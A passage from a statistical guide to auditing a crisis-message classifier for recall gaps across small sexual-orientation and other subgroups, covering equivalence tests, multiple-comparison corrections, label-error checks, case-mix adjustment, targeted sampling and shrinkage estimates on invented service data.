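| Gay or lesbian | 252/300 | −4.0 | −8.6 to 1.2 | −7.9 to 0.3 | Within margin |
| Bisexual | 80/100 | 0.0 | −7.2 to 9.2 | −6.2 to 7.6 | Within margin |
| Pansexual | 46/54 | −5.2 | −12.8 to 6.9 | −11.8 to 4.7 | Unresolved |
| Queer | 21/30 | 10.0 | −3.6 to 28.0 | −1.9 to 25.1 | Unresolved |
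| Asexual | 4/6 | 13.3 | −10.5 to 50.1 | −8.4 to 45.4 | Unresolved |

Asexual users have the largest observed gap, but the evidence is stronger for users who answered "unsure", whose gap is slightly smaller. An auditor who ranked groups by observed gap would therefore start with the wrong group. With six positives for asexual users, no result could have shown that their gap was within ten points.

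The comparison for pansexual users is unresolved only because their recall might be more than ten points higher than heterosexual users' recall. An auditor who cares only about whether a subgroup does worse can run just the first of the two one-sided tests, known as a non-inferiority test. The classifier would then pass for pansexual users, because the data rule out a shortfall of more than 4.7 points. The auditor also has to choose this test in advance.

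With enough data, an interval can exclude zero and still fall within the margin. If it ran from one to four points, the auditor should report both that the gap is real and that it is within the margin. An ordinary significance test alone would flag such a gap in any large group, even if it were too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* uses equivalence tests because, with more than 11,000 trials, almost any effect would have been significant.

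Detecting a gap also does not show that it exceeds the margin. An auditor who wants to report only gaps above a certain size can build that size into the test, as Cherian and Candès do in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023). One of their analyses flagged a subgroup only if the data ruled out a disparity of five points or less. That rule would not flag users who answered "unsure", because the data rule out only gaps below 4.5 points.

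All these verdicts apply only to respondents. The classifier passes for bisexual users based on an unweighted recall of 80%, but the reweighted recall was 65%.

### Resolution limits

For the smallest groups, the auditor can work out which results would be significant before looking at any. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) call the boundary between significant and non-significant results a resolution limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They studied rates of favourable and unfavourable decisions, such as approving or refusing a loan. If 30% of all people get an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six such decisions before the difference is significant. If the overall rate is 50%, it needs at least nine. If the overall rate is 90%, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant disadvantage, even when every member gets an unfavourable decision.

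Those figures have to be recalculated for recall, counting only positives and treating each miss as the unfavourable decision. If the classifier misses 20% of positives overall, three misses out of three in a subgroup are already significant, because that would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). With six positives, four misses are enough. If the classifier misses 60% overall, as the simpler SafeUT model did, a subgroup needs at least eight positives, all missed. With small subgroups, an auditor can therefore detect a near-total failure of a classifier that is good overall, but not a moderate failure.

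Ferrara and colleagues use a normal approximation when the group and everyone else each have at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable decisions. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates and updates it with the data. This makes the intervals for small groups more trustworthy, but they are still wide.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on their method, measured how often an audit detects a known gap in recall. It used artificial data in which a large reference group had a true recall of 85% and smaller groups had 70%. The audit detected the 15-point gap about 9% of the time for groups with five positives, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. The planning formula gives a similar result, with 80% power at about 73 positives. The audit also reported a gap in 7% of the groups that had none, so its 9% detection rate for the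 smallest groups was hardly better than chance.

The paper recommends treating a subgroup below the limit as unresolved and suggests collecting more data or pooling groups. If someone suspects harm in a group too small to test, it recommends using other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how it reaches its decisions. At a service like Cerebral, which first filters messages by a list of crisis phrases, an auditor could check whether the list includes the words a particular community uses.

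Trying to close unresolved gaps can produce improvements that shrink on new data. In the same experiment, one training method penalised every observed gap, including those in tiny groups. For the groups with the weakest evidence, it reduced the average gap by 9.0 points in the training data but only 3.7 points in new data. A method that gave less weight to gaps with little evidence reduced the average gap by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 points in new data, with a similar loss in overall performance. A developer who retrains a classifier to close a gap based on six conversations may mostly be fitting it to those six conversations.

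### The largest gap among many groups

Audits often summarise many subgroups with one number, such as the difference between the best and worst recall. This number exaggerates the disparity. Suppose ten groups have 20 positives each and the classifier's true recall is 80% in all of them. The standard error of each group's recall is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 8.9 points. Across ten groups, the best and worst results differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average, so chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points. The expected gap is about 21 points with five groups and about 33 with 20.

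Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarize performance gaps between groups, including the best-to-worst difference and the average distance from the mean. In simulations, all six overstated the true disparity. A survey that offers more orientations than genders could therefore make the classifier look less fair across orientations than across genders, even if true recall varied equally across both.

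They propose using the variance of the groups' scores, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected variance of the observed recalls = true variance + average squared standard error

The auditor estimates the last term and subtracts it from the variance of the observed recalls, setting the result to zero if it is negative. Suppose each of ten groups has 20 positives, and the classifier flags 19, 18, 17, 17, 16, 16, 15, 15, 14 and 13 of them. The best and worst recalls differ by 30 percentage points. The observed recalls have a variance of 0.00833, or a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The estimate of the last term is the average of recall × (1 − recall)/20, which is 0.00763. Subtracting it leaves a variance of 0.00071, or a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so chance accounts for most of the apparent variation.

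The correction needs another step if the auditor uses a bootstrap to put an interval around the result. The original sample already contains chance variation, and resampling adds a second layer of it. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract a larger term for each resample. For a group with n positives and a resampled recall of r, it is:

2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n²

They tested this "double-corrected" estimator on 100 simulated groups of about 50 people each. When all groups had the same true performance, the 95% intervals with no correction or a single correction never contained the true variance, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When true performance differed between groups, the intervals contained the true variance 10% to 15% of the time with no correction, 60% to 68% with the single correction and 93% to 95% with the double correction.

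The correction can change an audit's conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 American census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without a correction, the intervals indicated that the model's recall varied by race and by age. After the double correction, both intervals included zero.

Like the Wald interval, the method works poorly for very small groups. If the classifier catches all three positives in a group, that group contributes nothing to the correction, even though its recall is highly uncertain. The corrected variance also does not identify which group has low recall, so it can support an overall statement about the classifier but cannot replace the separate comparisons.

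### Correcting for many comparisons

Each comparison at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a gap where none exists, so the probability of at least one false finding rises with the number of comparisons. It is 26% for six independent comparisons and 64% for 20.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For the six orientations in the table of verdicts, each comparison would use a level of 0.05/6, or 0.83%, and a 99.17% interval. The interval for users who answered "unsure" would then run from 0.6 to 25.5 points, which still excludes zero. If the auditor had also compared genders and ethnic groups, making 15 comparisons in all, the interval would include zero and the verdict would change to unresolved. The auditor should list the comparisons in advance, because their number can change the verdict for a group.

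The correction costs power. With ten comparisons, a group with 191 positives has only a 50% chance of revealing a ten-point gap, down from 80%. Restoring the 80% takes about 366 positives. Two other corrections are less costly:

- **Holm–Bonferroni.** The auditor sorts the comparisons by strength of evidence. With ten comparisons, the strongest must pass at 0.05/10, the next at 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first failure. This gives the same protection against any false finding as the Bonferroni correction and never detects fewer gaps.
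- **Benjamini–Hochberg.** This limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps that the auditor reports, usually to 5%. It detects more gaps but makes a false one more likely. Roy and colleagues use it.

The choice of correction depends on what follows a reported gap. If the service would label more conversations from that group and test again, a false finding wastes some staff time, while a missed gap leaves people in danger without help. This favors Benjamini–Hochberg, or even no correction at a first stage. If the service would publish the finding or retrain the classifier, a stricter correction is easier to defend.

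An auditor who wants to claim that every subgroup is within the margin does not need to correct for multiple tests, because the claim already requires each subgroup to pass its own equivalence test. But this requirement is hard to meet. If ten subgroups each have an 80% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, all ten pass only 11% of the time.

### Combinations of characteristics

These problems are worst for intersectional groups, which combine answers to several questions. Testing all 210 combinations of gender, orientation and ethnicity at the 5% level would produce about ten false findings. With a Bonferroni correction, reliably detecting a ten-point gap would require about 670 positives per combination, but the invented service averages seven. Comparing every combination with every other would take 21,945 tests.

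*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), software for analysing medical imaging models, reduces the number of tests by comparing each group only with its complement, then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The complement is everyone who differs from the group on every characteristic, so women under 25 are compared with people aged 25 or over who are not women. A gap between the two could come entirely from age or entirely from gender. To find out whether a problem is specific to young women, the auditor would also have to compare them with older women and with young men.

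Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. With 210 combinations, some will have very low recall by chance, and an ordinary test of the worst one will often be significant because the auditor selected it for being extreme. An auditor who notices such a group can treat the apparent gap as a hypothesis and test it on new conversations.

Their software lets the user exclude groups below a minimum size. This preserves statistical power for the remaining groups, but Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups may further marginalise their members. An auditor can avoid this by listing the excluded groups as unresolved, with their counts where privacy allows.

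Roy and colleagues found their largest gaps between groups defined by combinations of characteristics. The gap between groups defined by both race and health insurance averaged 70 points, more than for any single characteristic. But the smallest of these groups had about three positives, so the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

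## Reasons for a gap other than worse classification

In the invented service's audit, the test showed a gap for only one subgroup, respondents who answered "unsure" to the question on sexual orientation. The classifier caught 68% of their urgent conversations, compared with 80% for heterosexual respondents. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the classifier may still be equally good at recognizing urgency in both groups' messages. The "unsure" group might write shorter messages, the reviewers might have labelled its conversations less reliably, or the shared threshold might be poorly suited to its scores. Precision and F1 can differ simply because one group is in crisis more often than another.

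### How the base rate moves precision and F1

Precision depends on recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-urgent texts that the classifier flags. For heterosexual users, the false-positive rate is 480 / 8,100, or 5.9%. The formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose three groups have the same recall, 80%, and the same false-positive rate, 5.9%, but different base rates:

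| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42% | 55% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 60% | 69% | 92.7% |
| 20% | 77% | 79% | 91.3% |

In 1,000 conversations from the first group, the classifier catches 40 of the 50 urgent ones and raises 56 false alarms. In 1,000 from the third group, it catches 160 of 200 and raises 47 false alarms. The classifier catches 80% of urgent conversations in every group, yet F1 is 24 points higher in the third group than in the first. Accuracy is higher in the first group, so an auditor could make either group look worse off by choosing which score to report.

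Crisis Text Line's rates of suicidal thoughts among young texters are 33% for gay or lesbian texters and 25% for heterosexual ones. At these rates, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate above would have a precision of 87% for the first group and 82% for the second. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) explains that when base rates differ and the classifier makes errors, equal recall and equal false-positive rates force precision to be unequal, so retraining cannot make all three equal.

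A difference in base rates can also conceal a gap. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined predictions of which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The predictions looked better for African American patients than for white patients, but when the researchers compared the groups at equal death rates, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients. The researchers caution that the public dataset has too few African American patients to generalise from.

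An audit should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate beside precision and F1. It can also recalculate each group's precision from its recall and false-positive rate, using one common base rate, to show how much of the precision gap remains when base rates are equal. The false-positive rate is easier to estimate than recall for small groups because most texts are not urgent. For asexual users, it is 3 out of 54 (5.6%), with an interval of 1.9% to 15.1%, far narrower than the interval for their recall.

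The audit should also state which error harms users of the service. Many services answer messages in order of arrival, so an urgent message without a flag waits behind less urgent ones. Swaminathan and colleagues note that in 2020 the American National Suicide Prevention Lifeline could respond to only about 30% of its chats and 56% of its texts. When capacity is that short, a person whose message the classifier misses may never get a reply, so a gap in recall matters most. A false alarm mainly takes up staff time if a counsellor only reads the message, but if a flag can lead to a police visit, a gap in false-positive rates harms users directly.

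### When the reference labels are wrong for one group

Errors in the reference labels can hide a gap. Suppose two groups each send 1,000 urgent conversations. Reviewers recognise 90% of group A's but only 60% of group B's, because they are less familiar with how group B writes. The classifier learned from labels like these, so it flags 80% of the urgent conversations that reviewers recognise and 6% of those they miss.

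| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent conversations that reviewers recognised | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged among these | 720 | 480 |
| Urgent conversations that reviewers overlooked | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged among these | 6 | 24 |
| Recall according to the labels | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| True recall | 72.6% | 50.4% |

The audit would find no gap, although the classifier misses half of group B's urgent conversations. The audit would also underestimate group B's base rate by 40%. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) raises a similar doubt about official American figures. They show more depression among women and white adults, but it is unclear how much of the difference is measurement error.

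Label errors can also create a gap. *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (Mishra and Gorana, 2021) tested commercial speech recognition on recordings of 112 Indian students speaking English. When scored against transcripts by hired transcribers, the software seemed to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones. But the transcribers, who were urban, had corrected the rural students' grammar despite instructions not to. Where the software had transcribed the students' actual words, the mismatch counted as an error. Once the researchers corrected the transcripts, the gap disappeared.

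For text, the best evidence concerns offensive language and emotion. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises 2019 work by Sap and others, in which classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found strong associations between annotators' identities and beliefs and how toxic they rated posts.

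*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to a crisis service. Three African American speakers of the dialect and nine other people labelled the emotions in 875 tweets. On tweets with many dialect features, the speakers marked more sadness and fear than the others did. If reviewers at a crisis service differed similarly, those from outside the community would label too few messages as positive. However, the three speakers also marked more emotion in tweets with fewer dialect features, so part of the difference may come from personal labelling habits.

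The four best models in that study mostly agreed more with the outsiders than with the speakers. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with few dialect features and 60% of those with many. It also missed sadness about three times as often in the dialect tweets. The study scored models against only the speakers' labels for the dialect tweets, but against everyone's labels for the rest. Because the speakers marked more emotion, this probably made the anger gap look smaller than it was and the sadness gap look larger.

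An auditor cannot assume which way outside raters err. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 people rated the toxicity of posts about eight groups. Three members of the group mentioned and three outsiders rated each post. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic. A language model generated these posts about the groups, so the ratings give little evidence of how outsiders read messages that members write. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that comparing insiders with outsiders hides disagreement within a community.

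### Testing the labels by blind relabelling

A service can test for group-specific label errors by having new reviewers reread a sample without seeing the original labels:

1. Draw conversations at random from each subgroup, including ones that neither the reviewers nor the classifier considered urgent. Rereading only the disagreements, as at SafeUT, cannot reveal risk that both missed.
2. Remove the original label, the classifier's output and the survey answers.
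3. Give each conversation to several reviewers, some of whom know the subgroup's language well.
4. Compare how often the new reviewers overturn the old labels in each subgroup.

Any rereading of the texts overturns some labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators respond inconsistently about 25% of the time. Overturned labels therefore suggest that one subgroup's labels are worse only if they are more common there than in other subgroups.

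Suppose the invented service does this for bisexual users, for whom the classifier's recall is 80%, the same as for heterosexual users. The new reviewers reread 300 conversations from each group that the original reviewers considered non-urgent and the classifier did not flag. They judge three of the heterosexual users' conversations (1%) and 12 of the bisexual users' (4%) to be urgent. There are 7,620 such conversations from heterosexual users and, say, 850 from bisexual users, so the classifier missed roughly 76 more urgent conversations from heterosexual users and 34 more from bisexual users.

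corrected recall, heterosexual users = 720 / (900 + 76) = 73.8%

corrected recall, bisexual users = 80 / (100 + 34) = 59.7%

A three-point difference in label error rates has turned equal recalls into a 14-point gap, because non-urgent conversations greatly outnumber urgent ones. The estimate is rough, since sampling error in the 12 overturned labels means the classifier could have missed between about 20 and 58 more urgent conversations from bisexual users. The service should also reread samples of the false alarms and the positives, because a false alarm that turns out to be urgent is a correct detection.

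Agreement among the original reviewers cannot replace this test. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a study of suicide risk in online posts, one psychiatrist labelled all 516 posts, and two colleagues from the same hospital department checked the reliability of the labels. If people with similar training misread a community's language in the same way, they will agree with each other. Retraining the classifier before checking the labels could also increase inequality between groups. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that standard methods for reducing unfairness can have this effect if the labels are less accurate for some groups.

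### Groups that send different kinds of messages

Even with perfect labels, a group can have lower recall because more of its messages are hard to classify. Epidemiologists call the composition of a group's cases its case mix. At a crisis service, case mix includes the topic and length of the messages and the severity of the crisis.

Text length alone can greatly change a classifier's error rates, as research on detectors of AI-written text shows. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes a detector for Kazakh that, at one threshold, wrongly flagged 82.2% of 50-word excerpts by human writers but only 7.9% of essays. A detector can also flag short texts less often than long ones. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a threshold chosen to flag 5% of human texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) flagged only 1% of those of ten tokens, and it also caught fewer of the short machine-written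 texts.

The gap can also depend on where people write. Rai and colleagues trained models to predict depression from Facebook posts. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces their results. The predictions of a model trained on white people's posts had a correlation of 0.39 with depression among white users and 0.13 among Black users. Training on Black people's posts did not raise the correlation for Black users above 0.13. *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024) suggests that Black users may keep signs of mental illness for more private settings than Facebook. If so, a classifier for private messages might show a much smaller gap.

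The gap for users who answered "unsure" could come entirely from length. Suppose their urgent conversations divide as follows:

| Urgent conversations | Heterosexual users, flagged/positives | "Unsure" users, flagged/positives |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 648/720 (90.0%) | 50/56 (89.3%) |
| Short | 72/180 (40.0%) | 18/44 (40.9%) |
| All | 720/900 (80.0%) | 68/100 (68.0%) |

Within each length, the classifier does about equally well for both groups. But 44% of the urgent conversations from "unsure" users are short, compared with 20% from heterosexual users. To adjust for this, the auditor gives heterosexual users the same mix as "unsure" users, so that each of their short conversations counts about three times as much as a long one:

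0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 40% = 68%

The adjusted gap is zero. With only six positives, the same calculation would be hopeless for asexual users.

### The causal argument for weighted comparisons

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) explains when such an adjustment should close a gap. A disaggregated evaluation reports performance separately for each subgroup. The paper uses causal diagrams to describe how the inputs (here, the messages), the true labels and group membership could be related. The table applies the paper's four basic cases to a crisis classifier that does not know which group a user belongs to.

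| Case | How the groups differ | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | They send different messages, but the same message is equally likely to be urgent whoever wrote it | Matching on the messages' features |
| Label shift | One is in crisis more often, but urgent messages read alike in both, as do non-urgent ones | Matching on the true label |
| Outcome shift | They send similar messages, but the same message is more likely to be urgent from one group | Neither |
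| Presentation shift | They are in crisis equally often but express it differently | Neither |

The precision table for three base rates is an example of label shift. Recall and the false-positive rate each stay the same across the three base rates because recall is calculated only from texts whose true label is positive, and the false-positive rate only from texts whose true label is negative.

Pfohl and colleagues conclude that none of these cases guarantees equal performance, even for an ideal model that calculates each person's risk as accurately as the inputs allow. More data would not change this. Comparing the groups' scores therefore gives only weak evidence of whether a developer did something wrong or whether the model is fair.

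Their comparison weights each person in the whole population by the estimated probability that someone with the same features belongs to the subgroup. It then subtracts the weighted population's score from the subgroup's score. If the result differs clearly from zero, the chosen features do not explain the gap. In simulations with 20,000 test cases for each kind of shift, the results generally matched the theory. The researchers also applied the method to Californian census data, where the true causes are unknown. Personal characteristics such as age and education explained more of the performance differences between ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

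### When adjusting hides the harm

A classifier that reads only the text gives identical messages identical scores. If an auditor could match groups on exact wording, every such classifier would pass, even a bad one. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Under covariate shift, their adjustment cannot separate gaps caused by messages that are inherently hard to judge from gaps caused by a model that learned too little from the messages one group sends.

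For example, if the list in Cerebral's phrase filter lacked a community's own phrases, an auditor who matched groups on whether a message contained a listed phrase would adjust away the failure that the audit should find.

The same caution applies to the "unsure" users, who may write briefly because they are young, frightened or worried about someone reading over their shoulder. The classifier still misses 32% of their urgent conversations, even though the adjusted gap is zero. The adjustment does show the developer that improving recall on short conversations would help "unsure" users most.

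An auditor should therefore report the unadjusted gap first and use the adjusted one to explain it. Adjusting for topic is easier to defend than adjusting for vocabulary, because a group's vocabulary is often the reason a classifier performs worse for that group. Severity ratings come from the same reviewers as the labels, so adjusting for severity is sensible only if the ratings are equally reliable for each group. Pfohl and colleagues likewise recommend using weighted comparisons alongside ordinary ones. Their basic analysis assumes that the data represent the people the model will serve, and selective disclosure can make that assumption false.

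### One threshold for everyone

A classifier can rank the conversations of two groups equally well and still catch far fewer from one of them. Suppose it gives these scores and flags everything above 0.55:

| | Urgent conversations | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Group B | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |

Within each group, every urgent conversation scores higher than every non-urgent one. But recall is 100% for group A and 50% for group B, because group B's scores are lower overall.

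*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduces measures for finding such shifts in classifiers of toxic comments. The measures are based on the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Here the AUC is 100% within each group. One measure compares one group's positives with the other group's negatives. Group B's urgent conversations score higher than group A's non-urgent ones in 15 of 16 pairs, or 94%. Another measure compares the two groups' positives. Group A's urgent conversations score higher than group B's in 88% of pairs, counting ties as half. Without a shift, the figure would be 50%.

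A shift can mean that the classifier underestimates one group's risk. To check, the auditor compares the groups' calibration, or how closely the scores match the actual share of urgent conversations. If conversations scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 are urgent more often in group B than in group A, the classifier underestimates group B's risk.

Recall can differ between groups even when the scores are well calibrated. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) gives an example in which 90% of professional thieves and 10% of amateur thieves reoffend. One group has 100 professionals and ten amateurs, and the other has ten professionals and 100 amateurs. A rule that flags every professional catches 99% of reoffenders in the first group and 47% in the second, with false-positive rates of 53% and 1%. The rule treats professionals the same way in both groups, and the gap comes from the different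 proportions of professionals and amateurs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with calibrated scores and base rates of 50% and 30%. At one shared threshold, recall was about 72% in the first group and 47% in the second, while precision was similar.

COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is the best-known real case. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) reports that it ranks Black and white defendants about equally well. Yet when an analysis in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) applied the same threshold to all defendants, recall was 72.0% for Black defendants and 49.3% for everyone else, and the false-positive rates were 44.8% and 22.0%. Raising the threshold for Black defendants lowered their recall to 62.8% and their false-positive rate to 34.3%.

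*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* argues that such gaps reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. A shared threshold holds everyone to the same standard, and forcing error rates to be equal can leave both groups worse off. This argument is strong when the scores use the available information well, but calibration alone doesn't show that they do. Suppose a classifier cannot read a group's slang and gives every message from that group a 10% risk, equal to the group's base rate. Its scores for the group are perfectly calibrated, yet any threshold above 10% flags none of the messages. The AUC within the group would reveal the problem, because it would be 50%, no better than guessing. Roy and colleagues report gaps in AUC and calibration alongside gaps in recall and false-positive rates, which helps separate differences in risk distribution from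 worse classification.

A separate threshold for each group could correct a shift in scores, but the service would have to know every user's group, and the invented service knows it for only 15% of conversations. Lowering the threshold for everyone doesn't require demographic data. In the example with eight scores per group, a shared threshold of 0.35 would catch all the urgent conversations with one false alarm, from group A. Real scores overlap more, so the service would have to read many more false alarms.

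## Getting better estimates for small groups

The invented service has six urgent conversations from asexual respondents, and the classifier flagged four of them. To estimate recall more precisely, an auditor can either find more urgent conversations from asexual users, which takes time and money, or use data from the service's other users as well. The second option takes almost no extra time or money, but it assumes that asexual users resemble the others.

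### Collecting for longer

Suppose the 100,000 test conversations are a random tenth of the million the service has stored. The other 900,000 have survey answers where users gave them, but no reference labels. About 540 of these conversations come from asexual respondents, and about 54 of those should be positives.

That is still far short of the 191 needed to detect a ten-point gap. At the same rates, collecting that many would take about two years at a service as busy as Crisis Text Line and more than 30 years at one with 100,000 conversations a year.

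Old conversations are weaker evidence about today's users. The auditor can rerun the current classifier on them, but slang and the mix of people who answer the survey change over time. A European service that relies on Article 4a may also have had to delete its users' answers after an earlier audit.

### Choosing which conversations to label

Suppose the service can pay reviewers to label 240 more conversations. If it drew them at random from the 900,000, it would most likely get none from asexual users. A random 240 of the 540 would contain about 24 positives. The auditor can find more by using the classifier's scores, because most positives are among the conversations that the classifier flagged or nearly flagged:

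| Classifier's score | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Positives found | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 63 | 63 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| Just below it | 77 | 77 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| Well below it | 400 | 100 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The weight is the number of conversations in the row divided by the number labelled. Each positive in the bottom row stands for four, so:

recall = 36 / (36 + 14 + 4) = 66.7%

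Without the weights, the estimate would be 36/51, or 70.6%, because the reviewers read a smaller share of the conversations that contain the worst misses.

The 240 labels include 51 positives instead of 24, but the recall estimate gains less precision than that increase suggests, because finding two positives in the bottom row instead of one would have changed recall to 62%. Allowing for this sensitivity, the standard error is about 7.7 points, the same as for 37 positives from a random draw. Combined with the original six positives, these labels reduce the minimum detectable gap from 52 points to about 21. Labelling the remaining 300 conversations as well would reduce it only to 18.

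*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system of this kind at Pinterest, which estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks the site's rules. Sampling in proportion to views multiplied by a risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

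Sampling high-scoring items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then carried very large weights.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples. This is cheap, but it is risky when positives are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items truly break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the crisis example, one wrong "urgent" label in the bottom row would count four times, so a human should check every positive there.

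The auditor can also adjust the selection as labels come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) does this for data with as few as one positive per million items, and reports a lower average error than existing methods for the same number of labels. The rule for choosing texts has to suit the service's threshold. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tests a rule that favours texts with a high p × (1 − p), where p is the classifier's score. This value is highest at a score of 0.5. At Cerebral, whose threshold was 0.01, the rule would mostly pick messages that the system had already flagged.

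Weights can correct for uneven selection only if every conversation had a known chance of selection above zero. Conversations that reached a reviewer through a complaint don't meet this condition. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) sampled from 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They made rejected responses about twice as likely to be picked as others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The estimated ratings stayed biased however many responses they drew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

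### Recruiting participants

A service can also pay members of a survey panel or ask a community organisation to invite its members. If 200 asexual participants each supplied one urgent message and the classifier flagged 160, recall would be 80%, with an interval of 73.9% to 85.0%. The auditor would also know every participant's orientation.

But that interval describes messages from volunteers, which may be easier or harder to classify than messages from users. A service can hardly recruit people in the middle of a suicidal crisis, so participants would have to imagine a message or supply an old one. Imagined messages probably state the danger more plainly than real ones. People who share old messages may leave out the most painful ones. Members of a community organisation are likely to be open about their orientation and to know the community's vocabulary, unlike a teenager who has told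 nobody. Recruiting more people in the same way would narrow the interval but would not remove these differences.

Social media posts from people with known demographics are also a poor substitute for private messages, because they are public and, as De Freitas notes, give a model little context.

Precision measured on recruited messages isn't meaningful either, because the auditor decides how many of them are urgent. Recruited messages are more useful for finding specific failures. If several participants describe suicidal thoughts with a phrase that the classifier misses, the developer can act on that at once. Good results on recruited messages are weaker evidence, and the auditor should report them separately from recall among real users.

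### Shrinkage, step by step

Shrinkage pulls each group's recall towards a common value, and pulls harder when the group has less data. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, give a version called empirical Bayes, which estimates the amount of pull from the data. For the invented service's seven orientation groups, it works as follows:

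1. Estimate the chance variation. Across the seven groups, the average of recall × (1 − recall), weighted by positives, is 0.159. For asexual users, the sampling variance is therefore 0.159/6 = 0.0265.
2. Estimate how much true recall varies between groups by subtracting the variation that chance would produce from the variation observed. This leaves a variance of 0.00175, or a standard deviation of about 4 points.
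3. Average the groups' recalls, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The result is 78.65%.
4. Calculate the weight for the group's own data, which is 0.00175 / (0.00175 + 0.0265) = 0.062.
5. Combine the two: 78.65 + 0.062 × (66.67 − 78.65) = 77.9%.

| Subgroup | Positives | Raw recall | Weight on own data | Smoothed recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 900 | 80.0% | 91% | 79.9% |
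| Gay or lesbian | 300 | 84.0% | 77% | 82.8% |
| Bisexual | 100 | 80.0% | 52% | 79.4% |
| Unsure | 100 | 68.0% | 52% | 73.1% |
| Pansexual | 54 | 85.2% | 37% | 81.1% |
| Queer | 30 | 70.0% | 25% | 76.5% |
| Asexual | 6 | 66.7% | 6% | 77.9% |

Shrinkage reduces chance variation but adds some bias. Suppose the true recall for asexual users is 70%. With six positives, the raw figure is typically off by about 19 points, while the smoothed figure is typically off by about 8, nearly always in the same direction. If their true recall is 40%, the raw figure is typically off by 20 points and the smoothed figure by 36. Shrinkage therefore makes estimates more accurate for fairly typical groups but less accurate for others.

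Medicine has used shrinkage for years. Medicare's Hospital Compare shrinks its estimates of hospitals' death rates because rates from small samples are unstable (*Association Between Spending and Survival of Chronic Heart Failure Across Veterans Affairs*). Researchers also shrink estimates of how well a drug works in subgroups of patients. Evidence from identical drug trials suggests that shrunken estimates can predict results better than standard ones (*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, 2026).

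### Borrowing more selectively

Empirical Bayes pulls every group's estimate towards the same value, even if some groups have more in common than others. Newer methods use more of what the auditor knows.

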